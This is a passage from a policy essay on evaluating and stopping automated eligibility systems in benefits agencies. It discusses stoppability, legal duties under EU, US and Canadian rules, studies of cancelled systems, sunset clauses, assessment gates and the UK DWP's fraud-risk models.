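When a recent update caused the problem, returning to an earlier version of the software is often the quickest solution. This requires that the agency kept that version and that it still works with today's databases. Canada's directive, in its 2023 text, required departments to obtain and safeguard every released version of proprietary components. Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed extending the duty to all software components, including those the government writes itself. To prove that it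 can go back, an agency should run last year's version on this week's applications. If the law has changed since then, going back won't help, because the old version would apply the old law.

Systems that only select claims for checks are much easier to stop, since nobody's payment depends on them. Amsterdam could end its Smart Check pilot and have caseworkers select claims again without delaying anyone's benefit.

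### Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework

The trigger for stopping a system should not depend only on error rates, as the Targeted Compliance Framework for jobseekers shows. The law gave officials discretion in April 2022, but the framework's software kept them from using it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the government had unlawfully cancelled the payments of 964 people by July 2024, when officials paused these cancellations.

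That is about eight people a week in a national system. A sample of a few hundred decisions could easily have included none of them, and officials would have found nothing wrong by checking the cancellations against the software's rules. But they knew the date the new law took effect. A rule to stop cancellations that day unless someone had shown that the process complied with the new law would have protected all 964 people.

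The pause was simpler than a full stop at the invented agency. It covered only cancellations, so the people concerned kept their income while the rest of the framework continued. The delay is harder to excuse because the pause did not require a manual fallback for every jobseeker in the country.

Correcting past cancellations is harder than pausing the system. Officials have to reconsider each cancellation and ask what they would have decided had they been able to use their discretion. Some people might have lost their payments lawfully anyway. Others are owed money for a period in which they may have fallen behind on rent, and back pay does not undo an eviction. The workload is still manageable, because at three hours each, 964 decisions would occupy fewer than two caseworkers for a year. The agency has to contact these people itself, since many will not know that their cancellation was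 unlawful.

### Legal duties to stop

The law in several places requires agencies to be able to stop a system, or to stop it in certain circumstances. The duties cover different parts of the problem:

| Rule | When it applies | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Whenever a high-risk system is in use | A way for the people overseeing it to interrupt it safely |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | The deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights | The deployer suspends use and informs the supplier and the authorities |
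| US memorandum M-25-21 | A high-impact system lacks the required safeguards | The agency stops using it, unless it has a waiver |
| Canada's directive, 2023 text | The system is unavailable | Recovery and continuity plans, at the higher impact levels |

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is mainly a design requirement. The supplier must build the system so that the people who oversee it can intervene or halt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure", as appropriate to the circumstances. Article 14 does not oblige anyone to use these controls, but Article 26 requires the deployer, here the benefits agency, to do so. The trigger in Article 26 is vague enough that an agency could argue for months about whether a rise in wrongful refusals endangers fundamental rights, so the agency still needs its own threshold.

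Neither article requires the agency to keep enough staff to take over if the system is stopped. The invented agency could have a stop button that works perfectly and still have 17,000 applicants waiting. Both duties, like the Act's duty to assess benefits systems, start in December 2027 and don't cover software that only executes coded rules.

The American memorandum has a more definite test, which is that federal agencies must stop using high-impact AI that lacks minimum safeguards such as testing before deployment, monitoring and human oversight. It gave them until April 2026 to put these safeguards in place. But an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement, including when compliance would seriously impede critical operations. An agency that has dismissed its caseworkers could easily make that argument, so the lack of a fallback can become a reason to keep using a deficient system.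 Anyone checking compliance should therefore count waivers as well as discontinued systems.

In 2023, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat required continuity plans in case a system was "unavailable". That wording fits a power cut better than a decision to suspend a system that is running normally and harming people.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat left the continuity clause out of the 2024 draft because, it said, the Policy on Government Security already required departments to plan for continuity. The Government of Canada lists greater consistency within its policies among the aims of the amendment adopted in June 2025. That aim is consistent with removing the clause but does not show whether the adopted version includes it. A department should plan for continuity in either case, since by the Secretariat's reasoning the security policy requires it anyway.

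Moving the duty to a security policy would still mean that people assessing an eligibility system no longer come across the question of continuity in the document that governs such systems. Security staff also tend to plan for failures and attacks. However, the same draft would have departments use their records of complaints and overrides to "identify issues and take corrective actions". Those records could be used to trigger a suspension, but "corrective actions" would also allow steps much weaker than that.

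### What led governments to cancel systems

Governments have stopped automated systems, sometimes after years of use. *Automating Public Services*, by Redden, Brand and colleagues at the Data Justice Lab (2022), identifies 61 systems that governments paused or cancelled in Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand and the United States, and records the factors behind each decision. The team asked experts in each country for cases and searched news reports, government documents and institutional websites. They also studied twelve cases in more depth and interviewed 23 people, mostly between February and September 2020.

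Of the 61 cases, 31 involved systems that had been in use, nine ended after a pilot or test, and three ended during development. The remaining 18 were bans or moratoriums imposed in advance, many on facial recognition, so they offer little guidance on how to halt a working system. Policing and law accounted for 32 of the cases, and welfare and benefits for 12.

Each case could have several factors:

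| Factor in the decision | Systems, out of 61 |
|---|---:|
| Government doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest from civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or discrimination | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Procurement or ownership | 6 |
| A company's decision to withdraw the system | 3 |
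| Other | 5 |

Doubts about whether the system worked were the most common factor in decisions to stop one, ahead of concern about discrimination. But officials often had outside prompting. Of the 31 systems already in use, 17 had attracted investigative or critical media coverage, and 18 ended because of a government review or a legal challenge. The four benefits cases studied in depth were Robodebt, SyRI, an automated fraud system in Michigan, and tools that British councils used to decide how thoroughly to verify claims. These ran for between about two and seven years.

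The three withdrawals by companies show why an agency needs a fallback even if it never intends to suspend its system: its supplier may withdraw it first. Clearview AI, for example, stopped offering its facial recognition service in Canada.

The study cannot show what makes a government stop a system, because it includes only systems that ended and cannot compare them with those that survived the same pressure. Critical media investigations preceded 24 cancellations. If journalists had criticised 30 systems in total, coverage would seem very effective, but if they had criticised 240, nine out of ten would have survived it. Robodebt withstood bad press, tribunal decisions and an Ombudsman's investigation for years, and a study of cancelled systems done in 2018 would have left it out.

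The search method is another problem because it probably inflates the share of cases involving the media. Redden and colleagues wanted to know what the public could easily access, and a system that ended after a newspaper investigation is much easier to find than one that a department quietly switched off. To learn which pressures work, researchers would have to start from a list of systems in use, such as a public register, and follow all of them for several years.

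### Why stopping gets harder

An agency may be able to stop a system in its first month but find it almost impossible to stop in its fifth year, even if the agency's legal authority hasn't changed. Contracts are one cause. If the supplier hosts the software, only its staff may be able to switch off a rule, and the agency may owe the full fee during a suspension. The supplier may also hold the case histories in a format that other software cannot read. The assessor should look for a contractual right to suspend part of the service at short notice, and for a tested export of the rules and data. Canada's 2023 directive reserved the government's right to access and test proprietary systems for audits and court cases, but that right does not include running them without the supplier.

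*AI and the Public Sector* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott, 2026), a policy paper for the British campaign organisation Open Rights Group, reports more than 1,500 public contracts for AI in the UK, worth £3.35 billion. These figures show the scale of public contracting for AI, but not how many public bodies could leave their supplier. The paper recommends procurement rules that avoid dependence on one vendor, and open-source alternatives that the public sector can adapt itself.

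Staff also lose the skills that a fallback needs. Yao (2026), in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, argues that each task successfully delegated to AI can remove a chance to practise the judgement behind it. The loss is easy to miss while the system keeps producing results, often faster and tidier than before. It becomes visible only when someone has to explain, repair or refuse the system's work, and by then the institution's procedures may assume that nobody will need to. The paper's argument is conceptual and does not measure loss of skill, but an agency can measure its own. If lack of practice slowed a manual decision at the invented agency from 45 to 60 minutes, a full manual service would need 64 caseworkers instead of 48, and suspending refusals would need 21 instead of 16.

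Yao also points out that being able to refuse automation means little if people cannot do anything after refusing. Likewise, an agency's authority to suspend its software means little if no one there remembers how to decide a claim without it.

Governments often count the savings from automation before the system has produced them, as Australia did with Robodebt. Stopping the system then creates a budget shortfall as well as a backlog. The invented agency would need 48 caseworkers without the software, so by keeping twelve it saves 36 posts. If it kept four of those 36, it could suspend all refusals without a growing backlog. At the design stage, giving up that ninth of the saving is a modest cost. Asking the finance ministry for the same four posts three years later is much harder, because the money already pays for something else.

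### Systems that outlast the government that bought them

A new government inherits the software, the contract and the smaller staff along with the office. Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, uses a formal model to examine what this can lead to. The model has three stages:

1. Legislation, organisational design and long-term investment establish the safeguards.
2. Under pressure to modernise, institutions choose how widely to automate and how far to standardise the criteria for approving a decision.
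3. A successor takes over. With probability δ it is autocratic, and with probability 1 − δ it is democratic.

A democratic successor serves the public within the arrangements it inherits, while an autocratic one weighs the potential gains from eroding the rules against the risk of detection, challenge and reversal. Review procedures mark each official action "pass" or "flag". Because the law is ambiguous in places, officials have to turn it into stable criteria, but more stable criteria make it easier for an insider to learn what will pass.

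The model has a threshold beyond which a bad-faith successor can exploit the system. Once safeguards deter blatant violations in the model, reforms that increase both auditability and standardisation can raise the risk, because they make the boundary easier to learn. A temporary push to modernise can also have lasting effects, since a later democratic government may find it too difficult to unwind the procedures enough to get back below the threshold.

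These results follow from the model's assumptions, not from observations of governments. Real administrations do not divide neatly into two types, and nobody knows the value of δ. Peterson is mainly concerned with generative AI, which needs a layer of checks before an agency can use it, but accepts that many kinds of standardised procedure can create the same weakness. The model therefore gives a reason to ask what a system would allow a hostile minister to do, but it does not estimate how likely that is.

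The paper's baseline has one change of power, but an eligibility system may stay in use through several. If the chance of a bad-faith successor were 10% each time, the chance of at least one in five changes would be 41%. The paper also explains why staff numbers matter for more than speed. In a traditional agency, a minister who wants to target opponents has to persuade many officials to interpret the rules selectively, and some of them will refuse or talk to the press. When an agency has twelve caseworkers and software decides most claims, far fewer people can object.

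### Sunset clauses and regular manual operation

A sunset clause ends a system's authorisation on a fixed date unless someone renews it. Mackenzie-Gray Scott proposes letting the UK Parliament and regulators impose one on any public-sector AI system that poses a high risk to human rights. Whoever decides on renewal would consider changes in the technology and the law, and the system's effects on society. A department can miss the scheduled review of a Canadian AIA and keep running its system, whereas missing a renewal under a sunset clause would end the system's authorisation.

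If the system's authorisation expires in the first year after an election, new ministers have to decide whether to keep the system instead of inheriting it by default. This protects against inertia more than against bad faith, because an autocratic government would renew a system that suited it. The legislature or an independent regulator should therefore make the decision.

A sunset clause is of little use unless the agency can manage without its software by the renewal date. If the authorisation lapsed at the invented agency now, the result would be the full stop described above, with more than 17,000 people waiting after twelve weeks. Any responsible legislature would renew the system to avoid that, whatever the evidence against it.

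Regular practice keeps caseworkers able to decide applications without the software. The agency could send a random 5% of applications, about 96 a week, to caseworkers who decide them without seeing the software's result. That would take 72 hours a week, or about two and a half caseworkers. The agency also needs these independent decisions to measure the software's error rate and check the trigger for stopping it.

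Once a year, the agency should run a larger drill. For one week, all twelve caseworkers could process a random quarter of new applications, about 480, with the software switched off for those claims. They would have to open the files, apply the current rules, write to the applicants and issue the payments. The drill would measure how long each application takes, replacing the assumed 45 minutes, and might show that a payment cannot go out without a code that only the software generates.

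Neither exercise provides the missing staff. But if the agency keeps the four extra posts, those caseworkers can handle the random 5% in normal times and move to the suspended refusals when a trigger is met. The regulator can then base renewal on how many claims staff decided in the latest drill, how long each took and the date the last applicant was paid.

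## How to combine the findings into a decision to deploy, change or stop

After these tests, an agency must turn a mixed set of results into one decision. It can combine them into a total score, which lets strength in one area offset weakness in another. Or it can set gates, which the system must pass however good its other results are.

Suppose the invented agency scores its system out of 10 in each of six areas and launches it if the total is at least 36. A system that scores 8 in five areas and 0 for stoppability totals 40, so the agency launches it even though nobody can suspend it. A gate on stoppability would prevent this launch.

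### Which questions suit a score and which need a gate

A score works well for choosing between acceptable options. If one design costs more and another takes two days longer to answer applicants, the agency has to weigh cost against speed, and a score at least makes that weighing visible.

Legal requirements need pass-or-fail gates, because fast decisions don't make an unlawful data source lawful. The ability to contest decisions and stop the system also needs gates, because the agency relies on appeals and suspensions when its other measurements turn out to be wrong or out of date. Good results on those measurements therefore can't make up for a missing way to appeal or suspend.

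Accuracy and bias need both a pass/fail limit and a weighing of trade-offs. No system or caseworker could meet a limit of zero wrongful refusals, so the agency can set the highest rate it will accept and, below that rate, weigh further improvements against their cost.

Canada's directive also combines scores and gates, since the score sets the impact level and each level carries fixed duties. The weakness is that the score can remove a gate. For the invented agency, one more mitigation point would remove the requirement that a human make the final decisions.

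### The case against gates

Gates are rigid. An agency that measures wrongful refusals at 7.9% may be allowed to launch while one that measures 8.1% is not, although chance could easily explain the difference. Gates also delay deployment, and the old process, which may be worse, continues in the meantime. If the invented agency's caseworkers wrongly refused 7% of entitled applicants, compared with the software's 5%, each year of delay would lead to 1,400 more wrongful refusals than using the software.

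Existing processes make expensive mistakes. The *Report on Accounts* (2026) from the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, reports that official error caused an estimated £1.1 billion in benefit overpayments and £1.2 billion in underpayments in 2025–26. Those figures don't separate staff mistakes from faults in existing software, so an agency still has to measure its own caseworkers on the same sample as the system.

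Greater accuracy would be a good reason to relax a limit on errors, but a poor reason to launch a system nobody can stop, because the agency can usually fix that problem separately. With four extra caseworkers, for example, the invented agency could suspend all refusals.

Too many gates would weaken the important ones, because officials would get used to waiving gates. A short list is better, with a public procedure for exceptions. Someone outside the programme must sign each exception, give reasons and set an expiry date, and nobody may waive a legal requirement. The agency can run a small trial before the system has passed every gate, provided staff decide each claim independently and the software's result affects nobody.

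### An assessment sheet

The sheet below has one row for each area. The invented agency would suspend refusals after launch if the rate of wrongful refusals reached 8%, so it makes no sense to launch above that limit. The limit on bias is a political choice, and another agency might set it lower.

| Area | Question | Evidence | Result that blocks launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often does the system refuse entitled people? | Staff decide a random sample without seeing its output | 8% or more, or any coded rule that contradicts the law |
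| Bias | Do entitled people in some groups face more refusals? | The same sample, with extra cases from small groups | One group's rate is more than double another's, with no lawful justification |
| Privacy | May the agency use each data source, and does it need to? | The legal basis, and a test of which decisions change without the data | A source without a legal basis, or a system that no outsider may inspect |
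| Exclusion | Can people who apply now still apply after launch? | A household survey, and trial applications by people without a device | No working route without a phone or internet access |
| Contestability | Can an applicant get a wrong decision changed in time? | A mock appeal, and a sample of failed appeals that independent staff decide again | Reviewers can't set aside the software's rule |
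| Stoppability | Can the agency suspend refusals and keep paying people? | A timed drill on real claims | Too few trained staff to decide the suspended claims |

Suppose the agency completes the sheet in November 2026 and hopes to launch in March 2027:

| Area | The agency's result | Passes? | Responsible official | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 5% wrongly refused, half of them by a rule on late wages that contradicts the law | No | Head of claims | 15 January, then quarterly |
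| Bias | 13% in the smaller group, 3% in the larger | No | Head of claims | 15 January, then quarterly |
| Privacy | No list of sources with their legal basis | Unknown | Data protection officer | 15 December, then yearly |
| Exclusion | About 20,000 entitled people don't apply; nobody has tested the software's effect on that number | Unknown | Head of public access | 1 February, then yearly |
| Contestability | Reviewers can correct data but not the rule | No | Head of appeals | 15 January, then yearly |
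| Stoppability | 12 caseworkers, when suspending refusals takes 16 | No | Chief executive | 1 February, then yearly |

A system that decides 95% of claims correctly therefore passes none of the six gates. An unknown result must count as a failure, because otherwise the agency would have a reason not to investigate. Some of the failures are cheap to fix, though. Correcting the rule on late wages would halve the wrongful refusal rate to 2.5%, and changing the reviewers' written authority may cost almost nothing.

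The gate is whether automation would add to the 20,000 people who don't apply. The manual process misses those people too, so they are not in themselves a reason to block the software.

Some fixes also conflict. To protect privacy, the tax office could answer only whether someone earns less than the limit. But Dana, the cleaner whose late wages led to her refusal, would then get a refusal letter with no income figure to check. The agency could ask for the yes-or-no answer first and request the amount only when the answer would lead to a refusal.

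### Automating only the approvals

The agency can also change the design. The software could approve claims by itself and send every proposed refusal to a caseworker.

| | Full automation | Automated approvals, human refusals | No automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims that staff decide each year | None | 32,000 | 100,000 |
| Hours | None | 24,000 | 75,000 |
| Caseworkers needed, apart from appeals | None | 15 to 16 | 48 |
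| Wrongful refusals | 3,500 | Those that staff don't catch | Unknown until tested |
| Wrongful approvals | 1,500 | 1,500, plus any that staff add | Unknown until tested |
| Practice at deciding claims | None | Daily | Daily |

The middle design needs about a third of the staff of a manual service. It also provides much of the fallback needed in a suspension, because the caseworkers who would take over the refusals already decide them every day. The twelve remaining caseworkers are too few, but correcting the late-wages rule first would cut the proposed refusals to 30,250, or about 22,700 hours of work. Sixteen caseworkers could handle that with nearly five weeks' leave each. Appeals would still need other staff.

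The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has run a similar design since May 2022 for Universal Credit advances, repayable sums that support people until their first regular payment. A model scores each request for fraud risk. If neither the model nor another control flags a request, the DWP pays it automatically, usually the same day. A caseworker decides the requests that the model flags, and the median delay for those approved is one day, according to the DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025).

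The design leaves several errors in place at the invented agency:

- The 1,500 wrongful approvals a year go through unseen, and some of those people may later have to repay the money.
- An approved claim can still be for too little, and no caseworker looks at it.
- Staff miss some wrongful refusals. If they caught only one in five, as in the audit with known answers, 2,800 would stand.
- The bias turns into a difference in waiting time. Even if staff corrected every wrongful refusal, 13% of entitled people in the smaller group would wait for a caseworker, compared with 3% in the larger group.
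- The 20,000 entitled people who never apply get nothing from it.

Caseworkers would also know that the software had proposed refusing every claim they received. The DWP deals with this by mixing randomly chosen requests with the high-risk ones, removing the risk scores and not telling staff which requests the model picked. At the invented agency, adding a random 5% of approvals would add 3,400 claims and 2,550 hours of work a year. Nine in ten claims that caseworkers reviewed would still be proposed refusals, so they would expect to refuse. It is therefore important to keep testing them on cases with known answers.

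### The UK's trial of machine learning for benefit reviews

In the DWP's 2026 trial, a model picks existing Universal Credit claims for a Targeted Case Review, in which an agent asks the claimant for evidence and interviews them. The trial doesn't concern the approval of claims. In the table, "shown" means that a published document or figure supports the entry, "claimed" means that the DWP has stated it without publishing the evidence, and "unknown" means that public accounts of the trial don't cover it.

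| Area | Entry | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | About a fifth of existing reviews find an incorrect claim | Shown |
| | How often the new model picks incorrect claims | Unknown |
| Bias | An earlier DWP model flagged some groups much more often | Shown |
| | The trial follows existing equality standards | Claimed |
| | The new model's results by group | Unknown |
| Privacy | Which data the model uses, and whether it needs them | Unknown |
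| Exclusion | Whether entitled people lose money because they can't complete a review | Unknown |
| Contestability | DWP staff make every decision on the selected cases | Claimed |
| | The DWP keeps some selection criteria from claimants | Shown |
| Stoppability | The DWP can go back to selecting claims by rules and at random | Shown |
| | It would consider alternatives if the model did badly | Claimed |
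| | Who can end the trial, on what result and by what date | Unknown |

The reported 21% of reviews that find errors is close to the 20% for 2024–25 in the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025). The DWP had expected 24%, the same as the share of incorrect claims it found in a random sample. The random sample counted any error of 10p or more, while reviewers look for larger ones, so the slightly lower rate in reviews may not mean that selecting claims by rules works worse than picking them at random. A fair test of the new model would have the same staff review claims chosen by the model, by the existing rules and at random, without knowing how each claim was chosen, and count errors in the same way.

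A better model would benefit claimants as well as the DWP. When 21% of reviewed claims are incorrect, staff have to review 4,762 claims to find 1,000 incorrect ones. At 30%, they would have to review 3,333, so about 1,400 fewer people would go through a review.

The DWP's main safeguard is that a person makes the final decision. The National Audit Office confirms that the contractor's agents who carry out many of the reviews may not decide entitlement and must pass those cases to DWP staff. But a final decision by a person does not help the four in five people whose claims were correct and who had to produce evidence anyway. Little is known about how they fare. *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson, 2026) is the first empirical study of the reviews and draws on interviews with 22 claimants.

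### The DWP's earlier fairness analyses

The evidence on bias comes mainly from the advances model. The DWP analysed it in February 2024 and reported no "immediate concerns of discrimination". It did not publish the results, but the Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained the analysis under freedom of information law. The analysis showed statistically significant disparities for age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*.

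The DWP published a fuller analysis in July 2025, covering the year to March 2025. It compared how often the model flagged each group with how often staff then refused the request:

| Group and comparison group | Chance of a flag | Chance that staff refuse a flagged request |
|---|---:|---:|
| Aged 55–65, compared with 35–44 | 2.80 times | 0.58 times |
| Non-UK nationals, compared with UK nationals | 2.27 times | 0.97 times |
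| People who reported an illness, compared with others | 0.37 times | 0.55 times |

Flags on non-UK nationals were right about as often as flags on UK nationals, so by that criterion the model treated the two groups equally. But it flagged non-UK nationals' requests at more than twice the rate, and the share of their requests it wrongly flagged was at least 2.27 times as high. Older people fared worse on both measures. The figures for reported illness point against the common claim that DWP tools single out disabled people, although a reported illness is not the same as a disability.

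Age was the only legally protected characteristic the DWP could test, because too few flagged claimants had answered its optional equality questions. The effects by race, sex and disability are therefore unknown.

The DWP weighed these results against the model's savings, the short delay and the human decision, and concluded that it was "reasonable and proportionate" to keep using the model while retraining it. Like a total score, this approach lets favourable findings offset unfavourable ones. Under the invented agency's gate, the DWP would have had to stop the model unless it could legally justify the gaps for older people and non-UK nationals.

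*Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, by the campaign group Big Brother Watch, reports similar disparities in several pilot tools. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK, looked into possible nationality discrimination in the advances model. *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (IMA, 2026) records that the IMA sought assurance from the DWP and took no further action, but this does not show that the model treats nationalities equally. This evidence does not show how the model now on trial behaves, but it is a good reason to test that model by group before expanding its use.

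### The case for savings and secrecy

The DWP overpaid an estimated £6.7 billion of Universal Credit in 2025–26. That was 8.5% of spending on the benefit, down from 9.7% the year before. By March 2025, the reviews had cost about £358 million and saved an estimated £581 million. The DWP now puts the savings at £1.7 billion, according to IBTimes UK.

Those savings come from the review programme, which began in 2022 without the new model. The model contributes only what it finds beyond the existing selection rules, and that figure is not public. Results from the advances model suggest that the contribution may be small. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reports that the advances model directly saved less than £5 million in three years, from about 7,000 refused requests, and that nobody knows what it cost. The DWP says it is three times as effective as random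 selection, but if fraud is very rare, most of its flags could still be wrong.

The DWP defends secrecy by arguing that fraudsters who knew the criteria could avoid them. This is a convincing reason to withhold exact indicators and cut-off scores, but a much weaker one for withholding results by group. The DWP withheld its 2024 analysis, saying that publication would undermine the model, then published detailed results a year later and kept using the model. Its public transparency record for the model also has 17 redacted fields, including the quantity of data involved. An independent expert could inspect the confidential parts, which would partly answer the objection that the Dutch court raised about SyRI.

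On this record, the DWP can justify a trial but not yet a full rollout. It may have good internal results for the unknown entries. The National Audit Office's *DWP is innovating to improve services for customers and value for taxpayers*, published in October 2026, credits the department with testing and refining ideas before extending them. Publishing the error rate, overall and by group, and the threshold for ending the trial would fill the most important gaps without revealing any criteria.

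### How the process fails

A good sheet doesn't help if officials complete it badly, which is more likely when they assess their own systems. The DWP chose the measures for its advances model, ran the tests and judged the results. It also decides what to redact from its transparency record. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project told Trendall that departments risk "marking their own homework", because people can't appeal decisions about these records as they can appeal a refused freedom of information request.

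An assessment completed after an agency has committed to a system becomes a justification for that commitment. The DWP's first detailed fairness results appeared three years after the advances model went live. To check for this, an assessor can compare the date on the sheet with the dates of the supplier contract and the redundancy notices. If the invented agency had already dismissed 36 caseworkers, it would be under great pressure to pass its system.

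Copied answers are easier to detect. For example, the Canadian employment department answered three questions about impact with the same two sentences. A reviewer can search for repeated passages within a sheet and across an agency's other sheets, then pick three answers and ask for the raw data behind them.

The most serious failure is that nobody has the power to refuse a launch. In Amsterdam, an alderman had the power to end Smart Check and used it. In many agencies, the official who signs the assessment also promised that the system would save money, and a specialist who objects can only write a comment. The sheet should name someone outside the programme who can refuse the launch, and the assessor should ask whether that person has ever refused one.

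### What independent review adds and costs

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025) advises departments to allow one to three months for the review. Reviewers normally need at least five years' relevant experience and must disclose conflicts of interest, which can include being paid for the review. They first check the department's answers against the evidence to confirm the impact level. If they find discrepancies, they should pause the review until the department has addressed them.

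That check could catch a wrongly answered question or a doubtful claim to have a safeguard. But the department chooses the reviewers, who don't have to reproduce the system's outputs, and it may reject their recommendations if it gives reasons.

For the invented agency, a stronger review would include having two people independently decide 1,000 sample claims, which would take 1,500 hours, or nearly a year of one caseworker's time. Delaying the launch by three months for the review would use even more staff time, eight caseworker-years, because the agency needs 48 caseworkers until the launch and 16 after it. But reviewers might find the late-wages rule, which would otherwise cause the system to wrongly refuse 1,750 people in the first year. The agency can avoid much of the delay by starting the review while developers are still building the system.

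Independent oversight is also limited when the overseer cannot enforce its findings. Successive heads of the National Audit Office have qualified their audit opinion on benefit spending for 38 years in a row because of fraud and error, and the incorrect payments have continued. Mackenzie-Gray Scott proposes a public authority with enforcement powers, independent of government and industry and answerable to Parliament. He also proposes that each system be authorised for a specific use, and that any other use require a new authorisation. Under such a rule, if the DWP had approval to use a model to select cases for review, it would have to repeat the whole assessment before using that model to refuse claims.
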